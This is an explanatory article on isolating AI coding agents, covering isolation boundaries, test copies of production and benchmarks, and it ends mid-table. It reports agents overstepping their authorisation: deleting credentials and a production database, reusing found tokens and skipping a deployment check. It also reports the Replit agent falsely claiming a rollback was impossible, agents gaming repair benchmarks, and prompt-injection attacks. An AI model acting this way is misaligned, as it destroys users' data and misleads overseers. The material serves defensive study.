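# Sandboxing AI agents that modify software: isolation boundaries, what failed attempts leave behind, and the limits of containment

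## What is a sandbox for a software-changing agent meant to prevent?

A sandbox is an execution environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change and contact. Programmers have long used sandboxes to run software they do not trust. They now also use them for AI coding agents, which are language models that edit source files, run commands and change configuration to carry out a task described in ordinary language. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google and the open-source OpenHands. An agent can delete a database with the same tools it uses to fix a bug, and it often works with nobody watching each step. The sandbox is meant to keep its mistakes from affecting the systems and data that people depend on.

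### How an agent acts on a computer

The language model itself only produces text. The harness, the program around the model, passes it information and carries out its requests on the computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle from the maker's side. When a developer asks for a repair to a failing test, the harness assembles a prompt from the request, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command", or a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can take hundreds of rounds. The main product is usually the set of changes left on the disk, and the closing message serves as a record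 of the work.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare this arrangement with an operating system's kernel. Ordinary programs cannot open a file or a network connection by themselves. They must request access through system calls, which the kernel grants or refuses. In the comparison, the model is an untrusted user, tools are the system calls, and the harness is the kernel. The likeness is imperfect in practice, because in all four general-purpose assistants that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code controlling file access ran with the same privileges as the code processing input, which operating systems are designed to avoid.

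The kernel decides what a command may do based on the account that owns it. As Gyorffy points out in *Your coding agent has your keys*, the operating system treats a local agent as one more process belonging to the user, along with every shell, package manager or test runner the agent starts. File permissions therefore don't distinguish a command the developer typed from one the model proposed. In explaining why it built a Windows sandbox for Codex, OpenAI says that without one, the agent can do everything the user can do. On a developer's machine, that tends to include using private keys, cloud credentials and saved database passwords. The agent's reach therefore extends past the host, the machine and operating system on which it runs, and may extend to production, the live systems and data that real users depend on.

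### Three things to protect

A sandbox narrows those inherited permissions. OpenAI says that in Codex's default mode, the agent can read files almost anywhere but can write only inside the project directory, and it cannot access the internet unless the user allows it. OpenAI's developer documentation distinguishes this technical boundary from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask a person before crossing it. Programs that the agent launches, such as git or a package manager, are subject to the same boundary. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool and that external tool servers have to enforce their own limits, so a database tool that a user connects to a sandboxed agent may run outside the sandbox.

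A sandbox should protect systems from unwanted change, data from disclosure, and services from disruption, and a given set-up can do well on one of these and badly on another. Codex's default is fairly strong against unwanted change because most of the disk is read-only. It relies on the closed network to prevent disclosure, since the agent can still read private files, and whatever it reads goes to the model provider as part of the next prompt. Neither rule does much to prevent disruption, because a runaway test can exhaust the host's memory while writing only where it is allowed to. Preventing that requires separate limits on resources. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent design, lists the usual ones: quotas on the sandbox, plus caps on steps, running time and cost in the harness. A correct change can also cause disruption. Replit, whose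 platform lets people build applications by instructing an agent, warns its users that publishing a database change may briefly take an application offline.

### Four sources of harm

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts dangerous actions by cause and gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect. In one case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though the job could have belonged to a colleague.

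An agent can understand the task correctly and still do more than the user authorised. One agent met an authentication error and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Another, asked to "clean up old branches", issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only local copies.

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats this as the primary threat to coding agents and says the text can arrive through malicious repositories, pull requests, git histories, and the instruction files that agents load from a project. Anthropic gives the example of a file that tells the agent to send the project's secrets to an outside address "for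 validation". A hostile project can sometimes do harm without influencing the model. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a flaw in how Claude Code loaded projects that let a malicious repository extract data, including access keys, before the user had confirmed that they trusted it. Anthropic has since patched the flaw.

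The remaining source is deliberate pursuit of a goal past a restriction. Anthropic's category is narrower, covering a misaligned model with a goal of its own, and in March 2026 the company wrote that it did not see this in practice. Its later incident reports, discussed in a later section, complicate that statement. The March examples already include the broader kind, in which the agent bypasses an obstacle to reach the user's goal. After a deployment command failed its preliminary check, the agent ran it again with the option that skips the check. It is hard to tell from a list of commands whether this was deliberate circumvention or excess zeal.

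The cause of a dangerous action matters less for whether a sandbox is needed than for how strong its boundary has to be. Rashidi argues that a perfectly aligned model can still execute a dangerous action if nothing around it limits what is possible, and that an attacker who has taken over a model gains nothing if the execution layer refuses the action. An agent that has merely mistaken one directory for another will hit a permission error and probably stop there. The boundary has to be stronger against injected instructions, because whoever writes them can study it in advance and look for gaps.

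Asking a person before every risky step would in principle catch all four, and for some time this was the normal arrangement. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of such requests, which suggests that many have stopped reading them. Its substitute, auto mode, has a second model judge each action that simpler rules have not already allowed. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic staff. It also let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, mostly because it mistook an earlier remark by the user for consent. The sample is small, but Anthropic calls the 17% figure "the honest number". Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that Anthropic had decided to make auto mode standard for new sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026. As a result, people now review fewer of these actions before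 they happen.

### Measuring unrequested actions

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for agents that do more than the user asked. Each scenario pairs a harmless request with a prepared set of files and traps, which are actions outside the scope of the request. One scenario asks the agent to tidy a directory of five files: two project files, two pieces of rubbish, and an old-looking file that is the only copy of the production credentials. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four products tested deleted the credentials. Fixed rules, applied to the logged tool calls and the state of the files before and after, determine whether a run set off a trap. The benchmark has 500 scenarios, and Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials across Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI with six underlying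 models.

In the study's headline result, removing an explicit statement of what the user had authorised, and changing nothing else, raised the rate of unrequested actions on Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%. This result comes from a separate, hand-picked set of 76 paired scenarios, with Claude Code running GLM-4.6. The rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, though repeating the MiniMax run without the statement, using a different random seed, gave only 6.6%. In the 500-scenario set, which varies four other features along with the wording, the gap for GLM-4.6 shrinks to 2.6 percentage points and is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Telling an agent where its authority ends probably helps, but how much it helps in ordinary use is unsettled, and the statement should not be treated as a barrier.

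In the full set, the choice of product made a larger difference than the wording. OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, set off traps in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, while the other three products ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands' caution did not obviously reduce task completion, since it completed 74.8% of tasks and Claude Code completed 69.9%. The trap rates may be somewhat high, because human reviewers who checked a sample of 50 runs upheld only 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged, though the disagreements were confined to one type of scenario. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found unrequested actions in 19.51% of benign tasks over 10,000 runs, but it used scenarios generated to elicit the behaviour, so this figure does not estimate everyday frequency.

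Confining an agent to its project does not protect valuable files inside the project. The credentials file in the tidy-up scenario was in the working directory, where a sandbox like Codex's lets the agent write, so only a copy kept elsewhere would have saved it.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

An agent can destroy live data without an attacker or an escape, as happened in the best-known case. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application on Replit. After nine days, by SaaStr's account, Replit's agent deleted a production database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code. When some database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands.

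Those commands ran on live data because the preview version and the live application shared one database, something the SaaStr team admits it had never imagined. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and nothing in Replit's design at the time could use it to limit the agent's access to the database.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". An agent's report of the damage it has done is model output and can be wrong, and someone who believed this one might have given up on data that was still there. An agent can also destroy the backup. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of a company called PocketOS along with its backup, which was on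 the same storage volume.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" on 20 July and said the company had begun rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases. Fortune (2025) also reported better rollback and a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent but it cannot make them. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode amounts to an enforceable freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, every application has a development database, which the agent can edit, and a production database, which it cannot modify and reads through a read-only copy. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database still reach production with the user's approval, when they publish the application. Until June 2026, some applications that users had copied from one another still shared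 a database with the original.

### A worked example: the payments table

Later sections follow one invented task. An online shop records every sale in a table called `payments`, which holds several million rows in production. A new version of the shop's software needs the currency of each payment, so a developer writes a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database, to add a `currency` column. The script makes the column compulsory and gives no default value. It succeeds on the developer's machine, where the table is empty, but fails on a table with existing rows because those rows would have no value in the new column. Replit's documentation lists this change among those that need care. The developer asks an agent to repair the migration.

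| | What the agent needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The failing script and earlier migrations; the code that writes payments; the error message; the table's structure; rows realistic enough to reproduce the failure | Customers' names and card details; the production password; the developer's other files |
| Run | The migration tool; the test suite; git; a disposable database server of the same version as production | Deployment tools; any command on a production machine |
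| Contact | The disposable database; a package registry, if a dependency is missing | The production database; the live payment processor; the rest of the internet |

The harness also has to reach the model provider, but the commands it runs don't need that access. The package registry is the only outside address on the list. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a default in which commands have no network access until the user turns it on. Under a default like this, the developer would have to deliberately allow access to the registry.

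Each source of harm could plausibly arise here. The agent might fill every old row with US dollars, which would remove the error but mislabel each sale in euros. It might delete the rows that block the migration. A customer could have typed instructions into the reference field of a payment, and the agent would read them along with the rest of the row. Or, if its test database lacks the rows that cause the failure, the agent might find a production password in an old configuration file and try the script on the production database. A sandbox built to the table above would block that connection at the network. It would not stop the agent from filling the rows with US dollars, but that change would do no damage until somebody published the repair.

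## How do the different isolation boundaries work, and what does each cost?

Suppose the agent repairing the payments migration runs a script that tries to open an old configuration file in the developer's home directory, where someone saved the production password. The script makes a system call that names the file. The kernel looks up the path, checks the account's permissions and returns a file descriptor, a number the script can use to read the file. Without a sandbox, the developer's permissions are enough for the request to succeed.

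shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) counts roughly 340 system calls in Linux, with tens of millions of lines of code behind them. An exploitable flaw in any of that code may give a program control of the kernel, and with it every file on the machine. Isolation techniques therefore differ in which component turns down the request for the password file, and in how much code has to be free of such flaws for the refusal to hold. They also differ in what stops working for the developer.

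### Rules in the host's own kernel

The lightest sandboxes run the script as an ordinary process, and the host's kernel applies extra rules to it. Landlock, a Linux feature that needs no administrator rights, restricts a process to a list of directories. The sandboxing tool sets the list before the script starts, and any program the script launches inherits it. If the home directory is not on the list, attempts to open files there fail with a "permission denied" error, even though the developer's account owns them.

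Seccomp, also part of Linux, filters system calls by type. A basic seccomp filter can detect that the script is trying to open a file but not which file, so it cannot block only the one with the password. It is useful for blocking calls that a build rarely needs, such as those that load kernel extensions or trace other processes, which reduces the amount of kernel code the script can reach.

Namespaces control which resources are visible to a process. Linux has eight kinds, and each gives a group of processes its own version of one resource, such as the list of running processes, the network interfaces or the file system. Bubblewrap, the tool that Claude Code uses on Linux, can build a view of the file system that leaves out the home directory. If a process then tries to open a password file stored there, the kernel reports that the file does not exist. The equivalent on a Mac is Seatbelt,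 which has the macOS kernel check each request against a policy for the process that made it.

The kernel blocks only what the policy forbids. According to shayon.dev, the code editor Cursor generates a policy that lets the agent write to the open project and the temporary directory, and read the rest of the disk. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the same choice for Claude Code, and Codex's default is similar. Under all three policies, the script would get the password, and only the closed network would keep the script out of the production database.

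The host's kernel must also have no exploitable flaw in any system call that remains open. An attacker already running code on the laptop could use such a flaw to get past Seatbelt or Landlock. According to shayon.dev, this is a secondary worry on a developer's own machine, where the usual problem is an agent that is mostly helpful and occasionally careless. The developer gives up little, since the tools already on the machine keep working. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) ran Python, make, Node and pytest under rules of this kind, and the main adjustment was to grant each tool access to its temporary directories.

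### Containers

A container combines namespaces, a seccomp filter and cgroups, a kernel feature that limits the memory, processor time and number of processes a group of processes can use. It also has its own files, which come from a prepared bundle called an image. The kernel now looks up the script's path among these files, which don't include the developer's home directory unless somebody has attached it. The host's kernel still does the lookup, but it returns a "no such file" error.

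Docker's default filter blocks 40 to 50 system calls, which leaves about 300 that run directly in the host's kernel. One kernel vulnerability is therefore enough for an escape, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) points out. A flaw in the program that sets up the container can also allow one. In January 2024, such a flaw came to light in runc, the standard program for starting containers. Runc failed to close a file descriptor for the host before handing over control, so the container held a handle to the host's files although its namespaces were intact. Three more runc flaws followed in 2025, involving timing errors in attaching files that let a container write to protected parts of the host.

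Most of the extra work for the developer is building the image, which has to contain the right versions of the migration tool, the test suite and their dependencies. Containers need a Linux kernel, so on a Mac, Docker Desktop runs all of them inside one shared Linux virtual machine.

### gVisor: a second kernel in software

gVisor, a Google project, places another kernel between the script and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program written in the language Go. It intercepts the script's system calls and handles them itself, with its own versions of around 200 of them. To open a file on the host, the Sentry goes through a separate process, the Gofer, which reaches only the directories that the sandbox's configuration includes. If the home directory is not among them, the Sentry tells the script that the file does not exist. The script's own request never gets to the host's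 kernel.

An attacker would have to find a flaw in the Sentry and then reach the host using only the roughly 70 host system calls that the Sentry makes. The Sentry has had vulnerabilities, but it is much smaller than Linux and is written in Go, which rules out many of the memory errors that are possible in C. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs on the company's servers for claude.ai users, where the sandbox has to protect the company's systems and also protect customers from one another.

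Interception makes every system call slower. The slowdown is usually small for short scripts and tests, but large for programs that constantly read and write files, as installing a project's dependencies can require. Wang and Zheng add that build tools that depend on subtle details of system calls can have compatibility problems.

### MicroVMs: a separate kernel behind hardware

A virtual machine gives the script its own complete kernel, the guest kernel. The guest kernel looks for the password file on a virtual disk and does not find it, because the developer's real disk is not part of the virtual machine. Even a script that takes over the guest kernel cannot read the host's memory, because the processor blocks the attempt.

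A microVM is a virtual machine without the old PC hardware that ordinary ones imitate, so it starts faster and uses less memory. Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its Lambda service, is the best-known program for running microVMs, and it works only on Linux. Kata Containers works with Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, and starts each group of containers in a small virtual machine. Apple's Containerization framework, announced in 2025, gives each container on a Mac its own small virtual machine.

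The refusal depends on the host kernel's virtualisation support, the processor and the virtual machine monitor, a program on the host that imitates a disk and a network card for the guest. Together these expose far less code than a container can reach. Products usually share the project directory with the guest so that the agent can work on the developer's files. This exposes more code, because software on the host must then decide which paths belong to that directory. Anthropic warns that this software must follow symbolic links, files that point to other files, before it checks a path. Otherwise a link inside the project could lead to the password file.

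The separation causes small inconveniences for developers. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) tested five microVM sandboxes on a Mac and found that programs inside them received no notification when a file changed on the host. Tools that rebuild a project whenever somebody saves a file rely on those notifications. Developers also can't use a Linux guest to test native Mac applications.

Virtual machines can also make agents harder for security teams to monitor. Companies evaluating Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

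### WebAssembly: no system calls at all

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that began in web browsers. Code in this format cannot make system calls and can only call functions that the host program supplies through the WebAssembly runtime. If none of those functions opens files, the script cannot read the password. This protection depends on the runtime being correct, especially the checks that confine the code to its own block of memory. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) argues that security bugs are found more often in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly in Chrome, than in mature virtual machine software, though Docker has a microVM product to promote.

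Compatibility is the greater obstacle for a coding agent, which cannot install system packages or run arbitrary shell commands in a WebAssembly sandbox. Python's maintainers now support a WebAssembly build, and the Pyodide project supplies popular data packages such as NumPy and pandas. That may be enough for a calculation in a chat window, but the payments repair needs git, the migration tool and a database server, and each would need a WebAssembly version.

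### Agents that need to start containers

Developers usually run a disposable database, like the one in the payments repair, in a container. The Docker daemon, a background service, starts and manages containers and normally has administrator rights on its machine. An agent inside a container has no daemon of its own, and giving it one tends to undo the isolation.

If the developer connects the sandbox to the host's daemon, the agent can use it to start a new container with any host directory attached, including the home directory. Running another daemon inside the agent's container avoids this but requires elevated privileges, which developers often get through Docker's privileged mode. That mode turns off the seccomp filter, all restrictions on administrator powers and the separation from the host's devices. According to shayon.dev, the result is arguably weaker than a standard container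 without nesting.

A microVM suits such an agent better because the agent can have administrator rights over the guest but none over the host. For this reason, Docker Sandboxes, the company's product for coding agents, puts a private daemon in each microVM. For the payments repair alone, the developer can more simply start the database beforehand and give the agent only its address. This does not help when the task is to build and start new containers.

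### Sandlock and the measured costs

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for agents that run dozens of short commands a minute, each in a fresh sandbox, on a developer's Linux machine. It relies on rules in the host's kernel and needs neither administrator rights nor an image. Two kernel features, Landlock and seccomp, enforce the rules Sandlock can set in advance, such as which directories a command may read. A supervisor process outside the sandbox makes the remaining decisions.

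When a command tries to connect to a named server, the kernel pauses it and notifies Sandlock's supervisor. The supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. If it approved the address and let the call continue instead, the kernel would read the address again from the command's memory, where another thread could have changed it after the check. Before the supervisor inspects the arguments of a program that is about to start, it freezes every process that could alter them, and it refuses the call if it cannot freeze them.

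The application that launched the sandbox can use these pauses to tighten the rules, for instance by cutting off the network when package installation ends and the tests begin. Wang and Zheng caution that recognising a program by its name is no barrier, since hostile code can rename it. Sandlock can also chain commands that have different permissions. One stage might read the payment rows without network access, then pass a summary to a second stage that has network access but cannot open the rows. Instructions hidden in a row could then not send the table anywhere directly, but an attacker who controlled the first stage could still choose what it passed on.

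Wang and Zheng measured the slowdown on a six-core machine with 8 GB of memory. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, of which the sandbox added about 5, and about 44 times as long in Docker. Redis, an in-memory database, handled 75,200 writes a second in Sandlock and 75,500 with no sandbox, a difference within measurement noise. In Docker, it reached about 76% of the unsandboxed rate.

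Redis is a favourable case because, under fixed rules, few of its calls involve the supervisor. When the supervisor checked every network message, a round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, while Docker matched the unsandboxed time. This delay is negligible beside a call to a language model, which takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. The delay could matter more for file access. When Sandlock holds back a command's changes for later review, its default method has the supervisor handle every file the command opens. Wang and Zheng give no timings for a build in that mode.

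The table lists these measurements alongside figures for other boundaries. The estimates for those boundaries come from a comparison by Wang and Zheng, who did not benchmark the tools. For Firecracker, the table also includes the project's specification, as Docker quotes it.

| Boundary | Time to start | Memory and running speed | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | About 6 ms | Redis at full speed; 35 microseconds more per network round trip when the supervisor checks each message | Measurement |
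| Bubblewrap or firejail (process rules) | About 30 ms | No figure | Estimate |
| Docker container | About 260 ms | Redis at about 76% of full speed, with roughly three times the delay on its slowest requests | Measurement |
| gVisor | About 200 ms | Slower on every system call; no figure | Estimate |
| Firecracker microVM | About 100 ms (estimate); 125 ms (specification) | Under 5 MB of extra memory | Estimate and specification |

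The estimates are too rough to rank gVisor, Firecracker and Docker. How often a sandbox starts probably matters more than which of the three it is. At 30 commands a minute, starting a new container for each command would add about eight seconds of waiting to every minute, whereas using one container for the whole session adds a quarter of a second once. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, which advises development teams to use full virtual machines, says the extra overhead is usually modest compared with that of the model calls. Hosting services can also hide the delay by starting a virtual machine once, installing what it needs, saving its state and restoring copies within milliseconds. A Kubernetes project for agent sandboxes keeps a pool of them already running.

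Sandlock is fast, but it shares the host's kernel, so its isolation depends on that kernel having no exploitable flaws. It also requires Linux 6.12 or later. Its memory cap counts what a program requests, which will stop a runaway test but is weaker than cgroups against a program trying to exhaust the machine's memory. All ten of the paper's access checks gave the right result, but they tested ordinary requests, not attempts to break out. Wang and Zheng themselves recommend a microVM for running hostile programs from several customers on one machine.

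### SideKernel and how many people use a sandbox

Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Claude Code on Macs, to address the reasons people give for leaving sandboxes switched off. One command in a project directory starts a fresh microVM with that directory attached. Claude's login details stay on the Mac, where a small proxy adds them to requests to Anthropic. The user must approve any files brought in from outside the project, and can switch off all outbound traffic except to Anthropic's service.

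SideKernel is designed to contain a hostile agent that has full control of the guest, but some of its convenience features weaken the boundary. When a program in the guest opens a network port, SideKernel automatically makes that port reachable from the Mac. Prasakis accepts the risk that a hostile agent could use this to expose a malicious service.

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes on 23 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a user can paste an image into the agent's session or whether installed packages survive a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. Prasakis built one of the products and also wrote and ran the tests, and acknowledges the bias. The tests check for features and don't measure speed or resistance to attack. SideKernel has not had a formal security review.

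The survey behind the design is one of the few sources of data on how many people isolate their coding agents. Of 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Of those, 26 (38%) currently ran them in an isolated environment, seven had stopped doing so, and 35 never had. Prasakis found the respondents through professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online forums, and treats the answers as anecdotal. A third of the respondents worked in cybersecurity, so the share of ordinary users who isolate their agents is probably lower. Even a random sample of 68 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

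The wording of the question may have lowered the figure. Seven of the 35 who had never used an isolated environment said the sandbox built into their agent was enough. Counting them as users would raise the share to 33 of 68, or 49%. But some of the seven may not have had a working sandbox. Most respondents used Claude Code, and according to shayon.dev, both Claude Code and Gemini CLI had sandboxing off by default in February 2026. The survey shows little more than that many technically skilled people run agents without a sandbox.

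Of the 35 respondents who had never used one, 21 had never considered it and nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former users, eight complained of trouble with network ports, eight of having to set up their tools and logins from scratch, and seven of difficulty sharing files. Only four mentioned slowness. The numbers are small, but they suggest that configuration deters more people than the millisecond delays in the table.

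### Fewer approval prompts

A sandbox can also reduce the number of approval requests, which people tire of and start approving without scrutiny. The harness can run commands inside the boundary without asking, and needs to interrupt the user only when the agent tries to go outside it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. For Cursor, shayon.dev reports roughly 40% fewer interruptions than when asking about every command.

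Both numbers describe a company's own product, and the starting points differ, so they do not show that one sandbox is better than the other. They count interruptions, not accidents, and do not show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Anthropic's usage data suggest that supervision also changes with experience. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent partway through more often.

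Each remaining prompt matters more, because it may ask to run something outside the sandbox. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code, a tired user's click or a persuasive injected instruction can lead to a command running outside the sandbox. Claude Cowork users often cannot judge a shell command, so Anthropic gave that product a virtual machine and at first ran the entire agent inside it, with no outside process able to grant exceptions. Whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop to the host, so that Claude can still respond and help diagnose the fault, and kept only code execution inside the virtual machine.

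### Choosing a boundary

In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on autonomous agents. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC wants agents always to run in a sandbox and describes a scale of isolation, from running alongside other workloads with no separation to running on dedicated hardware. The NCSC recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration, because an agent might find and exploit a weakness in its own sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the agent's execution, the supporting infrastructure and the model service should be separate where possible.

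Dartmouth and Podala Narasimha explicitly warn against relying on a container. Dartmouth groups Docker with Seatbelt and bubblewrap because all three share the host's kernel, so a compromised agent could exploit kernel flaws. Podala Narasimha argues likewise for agents on Kubernetes. HMCTS's *Agentic Coding*, the guidance for developers at the courts service of England and Wales, requires a development container to keep agents out of other workspaces, while the University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai* describes a microVM set-up. A container is adequate for keeping a careless agent in one workspace if no other workspaces are attached to the container, but it is a poor choice for code that may have been written to attack the kernel.

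Lighter isolation is a reasonable choice when the agent works on its owner's code, runs many short commands and is more likely to make a mistake than to attack. Docker, which promotes microVMs, concedes that developers skip slow sandboxes. Process rules start in milliseconds, use the machine's existing tools and can differ from one command to the next. They would have stopped the payments script from reading the password file, provided the policy blocked reads of the home directory. If the agent also has to read text from strangers or run unchecked packages, a microVM is worth its extra start-up time, and the developer can still apply process rules inside it.

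All of these arrangements leave the project directory exposed if the agent can write to it. Claude Cowork offers finer control by letting users attach a folder as read-only, or with permission to change files but not delete them. The second setting would stop the agent from deleting the payments migration script, but not from overwriting it with a bad repair.

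## How can an agent test a change without touching production?

A sandbox keeps a bad repair of the payments migration from reaching customers. To find out whether the repair works, the agent also needs a copy of the system that resembles production closely enough to reproduce the original failure.

### Building a usable copy

The code is the easiest part to copy. Git, the version-control system most projects use, has a worktree feature that creates a second working directory, where the agent can edit files on its own branch while the developer keeps working in the first. The two directories share one store of history and settings, so a full, separate clone is safer for an unsupervised agent.

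The script must also run with the same versions of the database, migration tool and libraries as production. Lock files list the exact version of each library, and a digest, a fingerprint of an image's contents, identifies one exact container image. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article on Cursor's website, Jain describes an agent that had to fix a bug reported in 2019 in jq, a small data-processing tool. The test image contained a later version of jq in which the bug was already fixed, so the agent could not reproduce it.

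Building these environments by hand is tedious, so *MindForge* (Chen, Chawa and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to do it. Given a repository, a commit (a saved version of the code) and the original fix, the agents write a recipe for an image that contains the bug and a script that reports whether a later change has fixed it. An environment that works on one machine can still fail on another. Of the 500 real bugs from Python projects in SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI uses only the 484 it has validated on its own infrastructure, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

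The payments failure appears only when the table has rows, so the copy needs data. Real rows would expose customers' details to the model provider, but a masking program can replace names and card numbers with invented ones before the agent gets access. The program has to give the same customer the same invented name everywhere, or links between tables break. It also has to keep the features that the change depends on, such as missing values and the mix of countries. It should replace the free-text reference field entirely, which also removes any instructions planted there. Even after masking, an exact amount and time can be enough to identify a purchase. Synthetic data, which a program generates from scratch, avoids most of that risk but includes only the oddities that the program's author thought of. If an old import left some payments without a country, the program will probably not reproduce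 them.

A full copy of a large database can take hours to make and needs as much disk space as the original. A copy-on-write branch starts in seconds because it shares the original's stored pages. When either side changes a page, the storage system writes the new version separately and the other side keeps the old one. If the agent ruins the branch, the developer can discard it and make another. Branching saves less space when a migration updates every row, because that duplicates most of the table. A branch of production also contains every customer's details, so it is better to branch from a masked copy. It is also better to give the agent a login that production does not accept.

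Tests need stand-ins for outside services. Many payment processors offer a test mode that accepts fake card numbers, and a small program can return prepared answers in place of other services. A stand-in does only what somebody programmed it to do, so if it never times out or sends the same notification twice, the tests will not show how the shop handles those problems with the real processor.

### What dry runs and plans leave out

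Changes to configuration and infrastructure are harder to test in a copy, because much of their effect occurs in systems that belong to a cloud provider. The usual substitute is a preview. Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files, compares the files with its record of what exists and with what the provider reports, then prints a plan of the resources it would create, change or destroy. A reviewer who reads the plan can catch some serious mistakes, such as a seemingly harmless edit that would destroy the payments database and create an empty one in its place.

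Kubernetes has a dry-run mode that puts a request through the usual checks and then discards it. Since no container starts, a program that crashes on launch will pass. A dry run can also miss capacity problems. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which a growing workload uses up the network addresses available for new pods, the groups of containers that Kubernetes starts together. A dry run would still accept a request for more pods, because pods don't need addresses until they start.

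A plan can also go out of date. Terraform can save a plan and reject it if Terraform's record of the infrastructure has since changed, but that record may not include a change somebody made by hand in the provider's console. Making a plan requires credentials that can read production, and it runs plug-in code specified in the project's files. A separate system should therefore make the plan and give the agent only the output, with secrets removed.

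In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, rehearsing a migration on production can stop sales just as the real migration would, even if the agent cancels it at the end. The agent can run the migration inside a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all, so cancelling it leaves the rows unchanged. But the transaction holds its locks until it finishes, and other programs have to wait for those locks.

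### Live systems for agents to repair

Some effects appear only in a running system under load. Researchers have built complete systems for agents to work on, mostly to measure how well they repair faults. AIOpsLab and ITBench, both from 2025, run demonstration applications on Kubernetes and introduce faults into them. ITBench has 94 scenarios covering service reliability, security compliance and cost management. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) reports early success rates of 13.8% for reliability and 25.2% for security compliance.

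Those figures are now out of date. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) carried over 34 problems from the two benchmarks, and the best agent repaired 83.3% of them. Clark and colleagues also found that the original environments were easy to game. A loop that only restarts components could clear the alert in 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without removing the defect, and in both benchmarks an agent could find the programs causing the faults and switch them off.

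SREGym adds disk errors, combinations of faults, and overloads that continue after their cause is gone. It can also create minor, unrelated disturbances like those in a real system. On the 13 problems with new kinds of failure, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the fault in 28.2% of runs, compared with 60.8% on the older problems.

InfraBench uses containers, virtual machines and physical servers, depending on the task. Gao and colleagues point out that a container cannot replace a machine whose power the agent must control, and that a single process cannot reproduce a failure that depends on the state of other machines.

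*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a copy of production. It runs two real open-source applications, the shop software Saleor and the business system ERPNext, along with a workplace chat system the researchers built. Each attempt gets a new cluster with fixed software versions, starting data and generated traffic. The cluster needs elevated privileges that popular agent sandboxes do not provide, so Fu and colleagues rent a virtual machine for each one. The agent works from a container with narrow permissions and no direct internet access.

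| Environment | Tasks | When a repair passes | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older problems, rerun by Clark and colleagues | 34, mostly single faults in applications | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | 83.3%, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 |
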